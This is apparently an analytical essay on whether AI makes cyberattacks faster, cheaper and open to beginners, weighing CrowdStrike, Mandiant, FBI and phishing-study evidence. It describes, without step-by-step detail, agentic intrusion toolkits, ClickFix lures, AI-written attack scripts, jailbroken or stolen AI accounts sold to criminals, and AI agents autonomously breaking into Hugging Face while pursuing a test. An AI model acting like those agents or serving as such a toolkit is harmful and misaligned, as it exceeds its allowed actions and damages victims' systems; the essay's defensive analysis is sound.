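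This is most likely to happen with software flaws. In March, security veterans Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos told Otto (2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*) that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. An attacker who uses such a flaw may not need a stolen password or a gullible employee. Installing updates promptly is familiar advice too, but it doesn't help until the software's maker has released an update.

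### What would count against it

The strongest evidence against this view would be a rise in the share of break-ins that hit organisations with basic precautions in place. Investigators would have to record whether each victim used two-factor authentication everywhere and whether a fix for the exploited flaw was available at the time. A rise in attacks wouldn't be enough, because Augenbaum expects one. A very convincing fake wouldn't be enough either, unless it also fooled people who checked through a second channel.

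Official advice hasn't changed much. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI was making it easier to break into computer systems, including those of governments and police forces. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the agency recommended looking for suspicious network activity, dealing with software flaws and preventing unauthorised access. This only weakly supports Augenbaum, since security agencies recommend these measures after almost every kind of attack, whether or not they would have been enough to prevent it.

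The break-ins with the ARTEX framework would count against the claim that AI doesn't make criminals smarter if the attackers turned out to be beginners who couldn't have managed without AI. The attacker who broke into three organisations in five days in October isn't a counterexample, because CyberScoop described an experienced hacker.

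## The view that AI speeds up methods attackers already had

Adam Meyers agrees with Augenbaum that criminals who use AI still rely mostly on old methods. But he thinks those methods do more harm when an attacker can carry them out in minutes, because a company's defenders may not react in time. At CrowdStrike he leads more than 500 analysts, threat hunters and other specialists, who often watch intruders while they are at work, whereas Augenbaum usually met victims after the money was gone.

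### From "arms race" to "not undefendable"

In CrowdStrike's February press release, Meyers described an "AI arms race" in which AI was "compressing the time between intent and execution", so security teams had to work faster than attackers to win. At the press briefing, he discussed attackers' use of AI in malware such as LameHug and told reporters "we expect to see more of this", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He went further in CrowdStrike's *Speed, Stealth, and AI* (2026), a podcast episode from the same day, predicting that AI would "be the malware" rather than create it.

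He presumably meant that attackers will use AI agents where they once used prewritten programs. That would be a new kind of tool, but an agent that looks for passwords and copies files does what malware has done for decades.

In the spring Meyers focused on software vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike's *Adversary Universe Podcast*, which he co-hosts, devoted an episode to a "vuln-pocalypse", a flood of vulnerabilities found by advanced AI models. In Cyber Daily's *Q&A with Adam Meyers* (2026), published on 15 May, he said a zero-day was "not that big of a deal". An intruder who gets in through one still has to reach other machines, gain more access and find something worth taking, and CrowdStrike's hunters can catch them at any of those stages.

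He worried more about the number of flaws, which he thought AI could plausibly multiply by ten. He said this would be "an absolute bloodbath" for the people who have to install the fixes.

Meyers sounded most urgent in late summer. In August he told Shilovsky that the customary 30 days for installing a fix was "completely obsolete". A month later, at CrowdStrike's conference in Las Vegas, he said the company had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries", meaning attackers who work through AI agents, in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before. Nicole (2026) reported the remark in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, an article for SiliconANGLE, a technology news outlet whose video studio was a paid media partner of the conference.

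Meyers was calmer by October. CrowdStrike had been investigating attacks on South Korean financial institutions by someone who used ARTEX and other AI tools. At an online briefing on 8 October, he told Korean journalists that there was nothing really new about AI attacks. The agents worked faster and issued far more commands, he said, but defenders could still follow them with monitoring software on each machine. His comments appear in *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"* (방, 2026), which also contains an interview he gave to the news site ZDNet Korea.

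In that interview he said CrowdStrike was tracking at least six agentic adversaries, far fewer than the 26 he had mentioned in September. He may have been counting only the groups his team understood best. He also said his team was finding new ones every week, and had found twice as many in the latest three months as in the three before. The two totals can't be used to measure how quickly attackers are adopting agents, because it is unclear what he counted each time.

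In December he told CyberScoop that AI was largely "just doing what we already know" and that this was "not an undefendable situation". He said organisations with good basic security and a full view of their own systems could detect and stop these attacks. Over the year his tone changed more than his argument. He kept saying that attackers were getting faster, and he usually called their methods familiar.

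### The steps that AI shortens

The time between intent and execution starts when an attacker picks a target. The attacker has to learn who works at the company, who approves payments and which software it runs, then write a message that suits the recipient and build the web page it links to. CrowdStrike found that AI-related tools were helping phishing gangs research their targets, write the messages, build the pages and send spam.

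Once inside, attackers often use scripts, short programs that carry out a series of commands. The ransomware gang Punk Spider used scripts written by Google's Gemini to take passwords from victims' backup systems. It probably used the Chinese model DeepSeek to write others that shut down databases and destroyed evidence. CrowdStrike's analysts judged that scripts like these could make a gang noticeably better at these tasks without fundamentally changing how it operates.

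An AI agent can also remove the pauses between steps. Nicole quotes Meyers as saying that an agent working for Vault Panda, a Chinese group, issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds. If a person needed 30 seconds to read each result and type the next command, the same work would take more than nine hours.

AI saves less time for someone who can't tell whether its output is right. An experienced intruder may quickly spot a faulty script that a beginner would run, perhaps setting off an alarm. CrowdStrike's analysts thought moderately resourced groups such as Punk Spider probably gained the most from AI.

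Some of the company's examples involve more than speed. Frantic Tiger, a group it links to India, probably used AI to help build malware around unusual file formats it had little experience with. The analysts also wrote that AI can help attackers "adopt techniques beyond their existing areas of expertise". Meyers could be right about the methods even if some attackers are becoming more capable, because a technique that defenders already know can be new to the group using it.

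### Fake firms, translated lures and invented employees

CrowdStrike's examples of deception fit his description well. Chinese intelligence services used AI to create credible-looking consulting firms and approached former American officials through recruitment sites. Spies have long posed as recruiters, because people looking for work expect strangers to ask about their experience. But a fake firm has to look real when a careful target does a quick search for it, and AI can produce the necessary website and company profile much faster.

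The lures that Renaissance Spider translated into Ukrainian were "ClickFix" lures, which show a fake problem on the screen and persuade the visitor to fix it by running a command. The command installs software that gives the criminals remote control of the computer. Ukrainian speakers are more likely to trust the instructions if they are in fluent Ukrainian.

Famous Chollima, the North Korean group, created fake job applicants with AI-altered photographs and used coding assistants to do their work. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), by August the group had also built entire fake companies, with AI-generated websites, email systems and accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An employer who looked up an applicant's previous company might now find a fake one that looked real.

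The coding assistants are harder to describe as a gain in speed. They may let a member of the group who already programs well hold three jobs instead of one, but a member who doesn't may be able to keep a job only because of AI. CrowdStrike didn't report how well any of the members could program unaided.

### Two deadlines for defenders

Faster preparation lets a gang attack more companies, but only faster movement inside a network gives each company less time to react once the intruder is inside. Breakout time, which Meyers called the clearest signal of change, doesn't include preparation, so it can only show the effect of AI that attackers use after they get in, such as Punk Spider's scripts.

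Suppose a security team needs 5 minutes to notice an alarm, 20 to investigate it and 10 to cut the affected machine off from the network. Those 35 minutes would have been enough against an intruder with the 2024 average breakout time of 48 minutes, but not against one with the 2025 average of 29, even if both intruders used the same method.

To save time, the team could let software cut off a suspicious machine without asking anyone. But much of the activity that CrowdStrike's systems flag is harmless, and shutting down a computer each time would do more damage than most intruders do. *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026* (Underhill, 2026) describes how the company tries to deal with false alarms by building its AI agents around the procedures its human analysts follow and checking a sample of the agents' decisions against what a senior analyst would have done.

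The other deadline starts when a software maker announces a flaw and releases a fix. On 3 December 2025, developers announced and released a fix for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. SiliconANGLE reported that working attack code appeared the next day and that two Chinese groups were attacking within 24 hours. In the first four days, CrowdStrike's threat hunters investigated suspicious activity at more than 80 victims. A company that installed fixes once a month could have been exposed for weeks.

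Attackers don't necessarily need AI to move this fast. Meyers told Cyber Daily that Chinese attackers could already turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within two days. A Chinese hacking contest that ended in January had a track for doing this. AI could let less practised groups do the same, or leave defenders with far more flaws to fix in those two days.

Installing every fix immediately isn't realistic. Meyers cited a telephone company that has to shut down a switch to update it, which interrupts calls unless other equipment can take over. Many organisations therefore fix the flaws with the highest severity scores first, but he described two flaws in one remote-access product that this approach handled badly. The first let an outsider in with few privileges and scored about 5.5 out of 10. The second gave full control and scored 8.5, but some companies dismissed it because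 an attacker would already need access to the device. An attacker who used both could take over the device from outside.

He recommends starting with flaws that attackers are already using, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA publishes in a free list. Both flaws would have qualified. But a flaw gets onto the list only after somebody has been attacked and noticed, so if attackers strike within hours, the list won't help the first victims.

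### Good habits or constant monitoring

Augenbaum wants people to prevent crimes, while Meyers assumes that some intruders will get in and wants defenders to catch them before they do serious harm. Much of the disagreement comes from the victims each has in mind. The man who sent $5 million to fraudsters had no network for anyone to monitor, and the money was gone by the time he became suspicious. When a large company is attacked through a zero-day, no fix exists yet, and its employees' habits may make no difference.

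The two men agree more about basic precautions. When Meyers told CyberScoop that defenders could cope, he mentioned "good hygiene", the industry's term for routine precautions, before monitoring. After attending CrowdStrike's conference, Underhill wrote that the best-prepared organisations may be those that get the fundamentals right before AI tests them.

One case in CrowdStrike's February report shows why an organisation might need both. In August 2025 Cozy Bear, a Russian state group, targeted an American non-profit by posing as a trusted contact in instant messages. An employee sensibly asked for confirmation by email, and the attackers said they couldn't get to their computer just then. They later replied from the real person's email account, which they also controlled.

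A rule about which devices could log in then delayed the attackers. They spent hours over three days trying to get around it before they secured lasting access to the account. The rule was the kind of precaution Augenbaum favours, set up before the attack. The delay gave anyone monitoring the account several days to notice the failed attempts. CrowdStrike mentions no AI in this case, but an AI agent might have made the same attempts much faster, leaving less time to notice them.

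Faster attacks therefore change only some of a defender's work. A second login check works at any hour without anyone's attention, but updates have to be installed before attackers exploit the flaws they fix. A small firm that follows Augenbaum's advice conscientiously could still be too late if it updates its systems once a month. Meyers is right that speed matters for updates. He is less convincing if he means that every organisation needs people or software watching for intruders day and night. For a family or a shop with four employees, automatic updates and a second login check will usually be a better place to start.

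### CrowdStrike's advice and its products

CrowdStrike ended its February report with seven recommendations, followed by a catalogue of what it sells. Most of the recommendations clearly match something in the catalogue.

| Recommendation | What it involves | Related product or service |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI systems | Controlling which AI tools staff use and what data they enter | AI monitoring |
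| Protect accounts and online services | Login checks that resist phishing, limited access rights | Account protection |
| Remove gaps between monitoring systems | Following an intruder from a laptop to the cloud | Combined monitoring |
| Secure software development | Checking outside code before using it | No obvious match |
| Prioritise internet-facing devices | Fixing firewalls quickly and keeping records of activity | Software that ranks flaws by urgency |
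| Hunt for intruders | Studying likely attackers, giving analysts AI agents | Threat hunting, intelligence, AI agents |
| Prepare people | Teaching staff current tricks, rehearsing a break-in | Practice exercises |

A sceptic could say that CrowdStrike describes the threat in whatever way makes its products necessary. Customers need constant monitoring if attacks take minutes, and AI agents if people are too slow to respond. Meyers's October interview gives this objection some support. When 방 asked how to respond to attacks like those involving ARTEX, Meyers said that organisations had to be able to see what was happening on their systems, then named a new CrowdStrike monitoring product and two of the company's AI models. Kurtz had also argued in his conference speech for bringing advanced AI to defenders, CRN reported, while CrowdStrike was launching such models.

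In the company's defence, much of the advice costs little and doesn't require CrowdStrike's products, such as limiting access rights, turning on stronger login checks and rehearsing the response to a break-in. Several competitors also sell monitoring. Organisations need monitoring whoever recommends it, because somebody has to notice attackers who get in through a flaw that has no fix or with a password that an employee has given away.

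Meyers's claim that monitoring will still catch AI-assisted attackers needs more caution. He bases it on the intruders CrowdStrike has found, and its records can't include any it missed. Monitoring can also find an intruder too late. CrowdStrike reconstructed the October break-ins at three organisations in detail, but by then the attacker had already stolen passwords.

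## The view that AI lets unskilled people mount serious attacks

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, talks more about who can carry out attacks than Meyers does, who talks mostly about how they work. If AI lets a beginner do what used to take an expert, companies have more attackers to worry about, even when their security teams know the methods well.

### The foreword and the analysts

Kurtz's claim in the February foreword that AI had "elevated less sophisticated threat actors" is consistent with the finding of CrowdStrike's analysts that it had mainly improved established methods. Kurtz was describing the people who use those methods, and they can become more capable by learning a method that is already well established.

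The analysts came close to Kurtz's claim. At the end of their chapter on AI, they wrote that less sophisticated attackers were using AI to do things that their "limited technical understanding" would otherwise have prevented. This is uplift, but they added, as Kurtz did not in the foreword, that these attackers often make operational errors because they can't tell when the AI has given them something wrong.

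He also didn't mention that the analysts thought moderately resourced groups such as Punk Spider gained most. In their ransomware chapter, they counted that gang among the "sophisticated" attackers. Punk Spider may have fewer resources than a state, but its members aren't beginners, and the analysts didn't describe any of the AI users they named as beginners.

FunkLocker and RALord, the two ransomware programs with encryption flaws typical of WormGPT, may contain beginners' errors. Flawed encryption can let victims recover their files without paying. But CrowdStrike didn't say how skilled the programs' authors were, and an experienced criminal in a hurry could have made the same mistake.

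CrowdStrike's evidence for 2025 supports a weaker claim than the one in the foreword. AI let some beginners attempt attacks beyond their knowledge, but they often made mistakes.

### Kurtz's claims in June, September and December

Kurtz went further on the June earnings call, saying attackers could use "these new and future models to democratize destruction", according to MarketBeat's transcript. He said that now "any human or agent can be a vibe hacker" or, worse, wage attacks that threaten the survival of companies and the continuity of states. "Vibe hacker" is a play on "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI write it.

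Kurtz's use of "now" was premature, because most people couldn't use the models he was talking about. Anthropic had introduced Mythos to a selected group of companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar arrangement called Trusted Access for Cyber. Kurtz told investors on the same call that CrowdStrike had been in both from the start. His warning made more sense as a forecast about future models.

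This view was also part of a sales story. Kurtz said that boardroom conversations about whether a company was protected had quickly become opportunities for CrowdStrike, which he compared to a seller of picks and shovels in a gold rush. According to Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike delivers strong Q1, ups outlook*, CrowdStrike's competitor Palo Alto Networks also credited Mythos with raising demand.

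In September, at CrowdStrike's Fal.Con conference, Kurtz argued that AI changes who can attack. For years, he said, the industry had ranked attackers in a pyramid, with hacktivists (people who attack for a political cause) at the bottom, criminals in the middle and states at the top. According to CRN, he said the pyramid existed only because the ability to attack was scarce, and only a nation could pay for the talent, tools, infrastructure and patience that the best attacks needed. Once those abilities "become a prompt", he argued, the tiers disappear.

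His main example was the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents running on OpenAI's models attacked it without human direction. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that about 700 agents took part and that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the agents combined weaknesses ranging from previously unknown flaws to login details leaked online. Kurtz said the agents were only trying to pass a test, and that Hugging Face "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense".

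This is strong evidence that agents can supply the skill for a serious attack, because no human expert was guiding them. It is much weaker evidence that beginners could carry one out, since they would need enough money to run hundreds of agents and access to models like these, which came from one of the world's leading AI companies.

Even a beginner who had both wouldn't have everything on Kurtz's list. An agent can replace talent and many of the tools, but not a state's ability to fund an operation that earns nothing for years. CrowdStrike found Chinese groups breaking into firewalls and other network equipment to keep long-term access for intelligence work. States can use agents too. If AI "amplified the most advanced" attackers, as Kurtz wrote in February, every tier of the pyramid may have become more capable without the gaps between them closing.

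In the September speech, Kurtz also changed his description of the fastest breakout times in 2025 from "machine speed" to "human speed with better tools". This implies that the big change came after the period the February report covers. But CrowdStrike's October warning was more cautious than the speech, because the company described the rise of low-skilled hackers as still to come.

He used the speech to launch SafeMind, a set of AI models that practise attack and defence on a digital copy of a customer's network. CrowdStrike had developed it with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined him on stage. Huang predicted that attacks on companies would "grow exponentially", according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026).

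Kurtz made his most direct claim about unskilled people on CNBC's *Mad Money* on 2 December. He said he worried less about rogue agents than about toolkits that give ordinary attackers a fleet of agents, Thoelcke reported. His example was ARTEX, which criminals had already used in the break-ins the FBI warned about in November. "You just explain what you want," Kurtz said, and the agents carry it out.

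He added that 12,000 versions of the toolkit were in use. Anyone can copy and change open-source software, so many of those versions may be nearly identical, and some may belong to legitimate security testers. The number doesn't measure how many criminals use ARTEX or how often they succeed.

### How the pool of attackers could grow

The argument behind these statements doesn't need Kurtz's stronger language. Many people have a reason to attack somebody, such as debt, a grudge or a political cause, but most of them wouldn't know what to do with a stolen password. Their lack of skill has protected their potential victims. An AI agent can work out the steps and carry them out, so people with only a motive can now attack without becoming any more skilled.

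The number of capable attackers could grow a lot even if AI helps only a small share of unskilled people. Suppose a million people would commit a computer crime if they could, and 2,000 of them know how. If AI agents make it possible for just 1% of the others, the number who can rises to nearly 12,000, about six times as many.

If an AI agent gave beginners even moderate skill, they could do a lot of harm to organisations with weak defences, without having to match state hackers. CrowdStrike describes Vice Spider, a ransomware group that attacks schools, healthcare providers and local governments, as moderately skilled and reliant on well-established techniques.

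Augenbaum answered that criminals could already buy skill from each other. But a buyer has to find a seller, pay, and trust a criminal not to cheat. If AI were a good substitute for buying skill, one might expect the prices of criminal tools to fall. According to CrowdStrike's index of the criminal economy, the average price of loaders, which install other malicious software, fell by about 18% in 2025, while the prices of programs that steal passwords and programs that disguise malware each rose by about 11%. These changes are weak evidence either way, because beginners entering the market could push prices up, and the figures predate the criminal use of ARTEX.

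The argument also depends on beginners having access to capable models. OpenAI at first released its models' cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusted, but Brockman wrote that other companies had since released open-weight models with such capabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor for misuse or revoke access. OpenAI predicted in its cybersecurity action plan that the most advanced capabilities would not stay with a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors catch up.

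Criminals can also steal access to AI models. CrowdStrike's analysts planted login details for a decoy account, and one of the people who found them tried to use the account to run Anthropic's Claude in seven cloud regions. If the account had been real, its owner would probably have paid the bill.

Restrictions on the leading models can also hinder defenders. According to Kurtz, when Hugging Face tried to use an AI model to investigate the July break-in, the model's safeguards blocked the request. A criminal running a model without safeguards wouldn't face such refusals.

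### The August letter and other support

On 27 August, a day after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies and organisations predicted in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. The signatories included Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The number of signatories later reached 150.

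OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asked AI companies to give defenders access to capable models, money and practical help. It also asked governments to pay for the defence of understaffed essential services, and every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, but it set no deadlines.

The signatories made no explicit claim about unskilled attackers. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) came closer, saying in its summary that AI was making sophisticated capabilities cheaper and more accessible to attackers. The best support for that reading is the signatories' statement that AI "brings specialist skills to more defenders". If a hospital's only computer technician can get a specialist's skills from a model, a criminal with a similar model probably can too.

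The letter is weak evidence. It is a short appeal without data, and many of the signatories sell AI or security products. Visa and Mastercard are more interesting supporters because their main business is payments, which gives them good reason to fear fraud. But organisations could apply to add their names, so the growing list shows how widely companies shared the concern without adding evidence for it.

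The FBI has no product to sell, and it hears from victims too small to be CrowdStrike customers. Its cyber official Jason Bilnoski's remarks in September and its 5 December warning both fit Kurtz's view. But both would also be true if AI were mostly helping experienced criminals, because neither distinguishes experienced criminals from beginners.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own assessment of the Hugging Face break-in, and researchers covered by Fortune tested how cheaply agents could break into systems. This independent research supports the claim that agents can do skilled work, but it doesn't show how well a beginner would do with one.

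### Cheap attempts and failed attacks

The main objection to Kurtz's view is that a beginner with AI tools may still fail. They may miss errors in the AI's output, not realise that an agent has copied worthless files, or not know what to ask for next. Breaking in also doesn't earn money by itself, because a ransomware gang still has to negotiate with the victim, collect the payment and hide where it went.

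This objection was probably stronger in February than in December. The analysts wrote that people still had to check AI output because some of it was fabricated, but they expected this limitation to fade. If ARTEX works as Kurtz described, its agents do much of the checking themselves, so the user needs to understand less.

Beginners could also do a lot of harm while failing nearly every time. Suppose an expert gang attacks 100 companies a year and breaks into ten, while a beginner with an AI agent succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. If 1,000 beginners each try ten companies, they should break into about ten in total, which doubles the number of break-ins. At $3 an attempt, each beginner would spend $30, and about 99% of them would get nothing.

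Making many attempts works better when the attempts differ from one another. If 1,000 attackers try the same company, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will get in. But beginners with the same toolkit will probably try many of the same things, so a company that has closed those openings may stop them all. Low-effort attempts are therefore most dangerous when attackers spread them over thousands of organisations, because some will have left an account without a second login check or a known flaw unfixed.

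A failed attack can also show defenders what to look for. A careless beginner is easier to trace than a professional, though being traced may not matter much to someone in a country that won't arrest them.

An attack that fails for the criminal can still do serious damage. A beginner's faulty ransomware might scramble a hospital's records so badly that nobody can restore them, even if the hospital pays the ransom.

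## Whether AI explains faster, cheaper and more numerous attacks

Augenbaum, Meyers and Kurtz say that AI makes attacks faster, and Augenbaum adds that it makes them cheaper and more numerous. CrowdStrike measured faster intrusions in 2025, and researchers have shown that AI can tailor a phishing message for about three cents. But criminals were already getting faster, and stealing more, before they had language models, so AI can't explain the whole change.

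### What a 65% increase in speed means

The average breakout time in eCrime intrusions fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, a drop of about 40%. CrowdStrike called this a 65% increase in speed, which is also correct, since 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65. The percentages differ because one measures time and the other measures speed. Doubling a car's speed, for example, is a 100% increase in speed but cuts the journey time by 50%.

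Several reporters confused the increase in speed with the reduction in time. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Analysis Paints Worsening Cybersecurity Picture* (2026) reported a 65% reduction, which would have brought the average down to 17 minutes. Cawley wrote of a 65% decrease in his opening sentence and a 65% increase a few paragraphs later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker Breakout Time Falls to Just One Hour* (2024) had made the same mistake with an earlier report, describing a fall in the average from 84 minutes to 62 as a 35% drop. The time had fallen 26%, while the speed had risen 35%.

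CrowdStrike's 29-minute average covers every eCrime intrusion in which it measured a breakout time, whether or not the intruder used AI. A more serious misreading is to treat it as an average for AI attacks. Cawley told his readers that the average "AI-powered" attack took 29 minutes, and National Technology News' *AI cyber attacks grow by nearly 100 per cent in 2025* (2026) credited AI with the whole 65%. Cawley also counted Chatty Spider's attack on a law firm as AI-powered, although CrowdStrike does not mention AI in its account of it.

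CrowdStrike encouraged this reading. Its press release introduced the figure with "As AI accelerated attacks", although the company had not separated AI's effect from other possible causes of the speedup. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026) reported both the percentage and the definition correctly, and put more weight on other causes.

### Five years of falling breakout times

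CrowdStrike published the averages back to 2021, which makes it possible to see how much of the fall came before criminals used AI widely.

| Year | Average eCrime breakout time | Change in time from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

The average fell by 69 minutes, or about 70%. Language models can have contributed almost nothing to the first 14 minutes of that fall, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. The average fell another 22 minutes in 2023. Early the next year, CrowdStrike (2024) still listed criminals' use of generative AI among the threats to come. So a little over half of the fall came before the company was treating AI as a major part of criminals' work.

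However, the 2025 drop was the steepest of the four, and AI use was spreading at the time. From 2021 to 2024, the average fell by about 21% a year. Another year at that rate would have brought it to about 38 minutes, some nine minutes above the actual figure.

AI's effect could be smaller or larger than those nine minutes. Something else may have changed in 2025. AI may also have saved criminals some time in 2023 and 2024, which would make it partly responsible for the trend, and the trend might have slowed without AI, since each further minute is probably harder to save. But about half of the 19-minute drop could have been expected from the earlier figures.

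The record for the fastest breakout has fallen in much the same way, from two minutes and seven seconds in 2023 to 51 seconds in 2024 and 27 seconds in 2025. The larger proportional drop came in 2024. Nobody can learn the layout of an unfamiliar network in 27 seconds, so the intruder had presumably automated the steps or already knew where to go. An ordinary script written in advance by a person can run the steps that quickly without AI.

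### Other reasons intruders got faster

Stolen logins are one likely cause of the faster attacks. An intruder with an employee's password can log in to the first machine without having to break in, and can often use the same password on the next. In 2022, when the average breakout time fell to 84 minutes, CrowdStrike (2023) reported that advertisements by access brokers, criminals who sell ways into other people's networks, had risen 112%. A year later, it described attackers using stolen credentials to speed up their attacks.

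The share of malware-free detections is consistent with this, but mainly for the earlier years. It rose from 51% in 2020 to 71% in 2022, but only from 79% in 2024 to 82% in 2025. A rise of three percentage points can't explain much of a 40% fall in breakout time.

Practice also makes attacks faster, because a gang that has done the same thing many times doesn't need to stop and work out what comes next. Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for attacks on retailers, insurers and airlines, usually starts by phoning a company's help desk and persuading someone to reset a password. In one intrusion in mid-2025, the group had a copy of the company's main database of accounts and passwords within three hours, and touched only one computer with security software. CrowdStrike describes this as one of the group's core techniques and doesn't mention AI.

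Meyers told CyberScoop that large organisations often have separate teams monitoring their office computers, user accounts and cloud systems, and that intruders move through the gaps between them. These gaps leave attackers with fewer obstacles, so they can move faster with or without AI.

The average breakout time can fall even when no intruder has become faster, because it leaves out intruders who never reach a second machine. Suppose five intruders would need 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120 minutes to reach one, an average of 48. The next year the same five try again at the same speeds, but better defences catch the slowest on the first machine. The remaining four average 30 minutes, so the improvement in defence makes intruders look faster.

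A change in which gangs are most active could have a similar effect. Punk Spider more than doubled its intrusions in 2025, and if it is faster than most gangs, the increase would have lowered the average. CrowdStrike could test this by comparing each gang's times in 2025 with the same gang's times in 2024. It could also compare Punk Spider's intrusions that used AI-written scripts with those that didn't.

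The clearest examples of criminals using AI to speed up work inside a network, such as the ARTEX break-ins, come from 2026, but the 29-minute average covers 2025. The 2026 average should therefore be a better test of whether AI explains faster attacks.

### A different clock at Mandiant

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, measured an even larger gain in speed and had a good explanation that didn't involve AI. Many criminal groups specialise. One gets into a network, often through a malicious advertisement or a fake error message, and passes the access to another that steals data or installs ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported that the median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

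Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, says the wait fell from hours to seconds because the groups cooperate more closely. The first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred tools during the original break-in, so the tools are ready at once. Mandiant adds that more of these groups now work together directly instead of buying and selling access on underground markets.

Hand-off time isn't the same as breakout time, because a hand-off can happen on a single machine. But Mandiant's figure is a reason not to assume that anything too fast for a person must be done by AI.

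Mandiant's data also show that not every attacker moves quickly. Intruders detected in 2025 had spent a median of 14 days in the network, up from 11 days the year before. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for both espionage cases and North Koreans working under false identities. Spies gain more by staying unnoticed than by finishing early, and CrowdStrike's average breakout time excludes them.

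Kutscher wrote that attackers were using AI to speed up their work, but that he didn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". He thought most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Google sells both AI models and security services, so it has commercial reasons both to downplay the danger and to emphasise it. But Mandiant investigates many of the same kinds of intrusion as CrowdStrike, and its summary of the year gives AI a much smaller role than CrowdStrike's report does.

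### The market for AI crime tools

Prices are a more direct measure of whether AI has made crime cheaper. At the Infosecurity Europe conference on 2 June, Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, a former deputy cyber director at the FBI, described what her team had found on sale after analysing about 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five specialised criminal markets. Posts mentioning AI-powered tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, Muncaster reported in Infosecurity Magazine on 3 June.

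Kaiser sorted the goods into four kinds:

- language models without safeguards, either altered versions of ordinary models or ones built for crime
- tools for faking a voice, a face or an identity check, some of which need only three seconds of recorded speech
- AI built into malware and other criminal services, such as an automated call centre that works in 25 languages and plays office noise in the background
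- stolen accounts for ordinary AI services, and versions of those services with their restrictions bypassed

The stolen and unrestricted services made up most of the market and were the cheapest. A stolen ChatGPT account cost as little as ten cents. Many sellers offered a free version with paid upgrades, and automated Telegram accounts took orders and handled customer service. Kaiser concluded that the financial barrier to entering cybercrime was "virtually zero".

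The low prices are more informative than the growth in posts. The increase of about 3,800% is from a base of only 38 posts, and a few sellers with automated accounts could produce hundreds of advertisements. Mentions can also rise for reasons that have little to do with crime. CrowdStrike counted references to AI models in forums throughout 2025 and found that most increases followed new releases, service outages or complaints about performance.

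Sellers also exaggerate. One claimed that its tool got past 92% of the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers. Kaiser had better evidence of demand for the tool. Criminals were looking for pirated copies, which suggests that at least some of them believed in it.

An attack costs more than the ten-cent account, because the criminal still needs victims, a way to reach them and a way to collect the money. The account gives the buyer a chatbot that other people can use for free, perhaps with paid features and somebody else's name on the account. The saving could be much larger for the call centre, because a fraud gang would otherwise have to find and pay people who speak each language.

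### What AI does to the cost of phishing

Two experiments measured how well AI writes phishing emails tailored to a particular person. The smaller, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked on the link, compared with 54% of those who received messages from human experts, 54% of those whose messages an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% of those whose messages came from a person working with the AI. The system's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases.

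If the groups were about the same size, each had only about 25 people, so one person's click changed a group's click rate by four percentage points. Samples that small are enough to show that the tailored messages did much better than the control, but not that AI is exactly as persuasive as an expert, because the true rate for either could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

The larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, had about 7,700 participants. The researchers gave their system nothing but email addresses. It searched the web for information about each person and wrote a message to suit. Phishing Tackle, a security training company, lists the share of people who clicked:

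| Type of message | Written by | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | A person | 4.1% |
| Generic | AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised | AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised, sent to about 100 people | A person | 24.2% |

The researchers say personalised AI messages had almost triple the rate of generic ones, while BIFOLD, their institute in Berlin, says 2.4 times. Both can be right, because the 10.0% rate for personalised AI messages is 2.7 times the rate for generic messages written by AI and 2.4 times the rate for generic messages written by a person.

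People clicked about as often on generic messages written by AI as on those written by a person. This counts against the common explanation that AI phishing succeeds because its spelling and grammar are good. At least among this university's staff, the advantage came from knowing something about the recipient.

The hand-written messages got more than twice as many clicks as the automated ones, a much worse result for AI than the tie in the smaller study. However, the hand-written sample was small, and BIFOLD argues that the study's design probably understated the AI's effect. AI can also be worth using even if it gets fewer clicks than a person, because the automated personalisation cost only about three cents per email.

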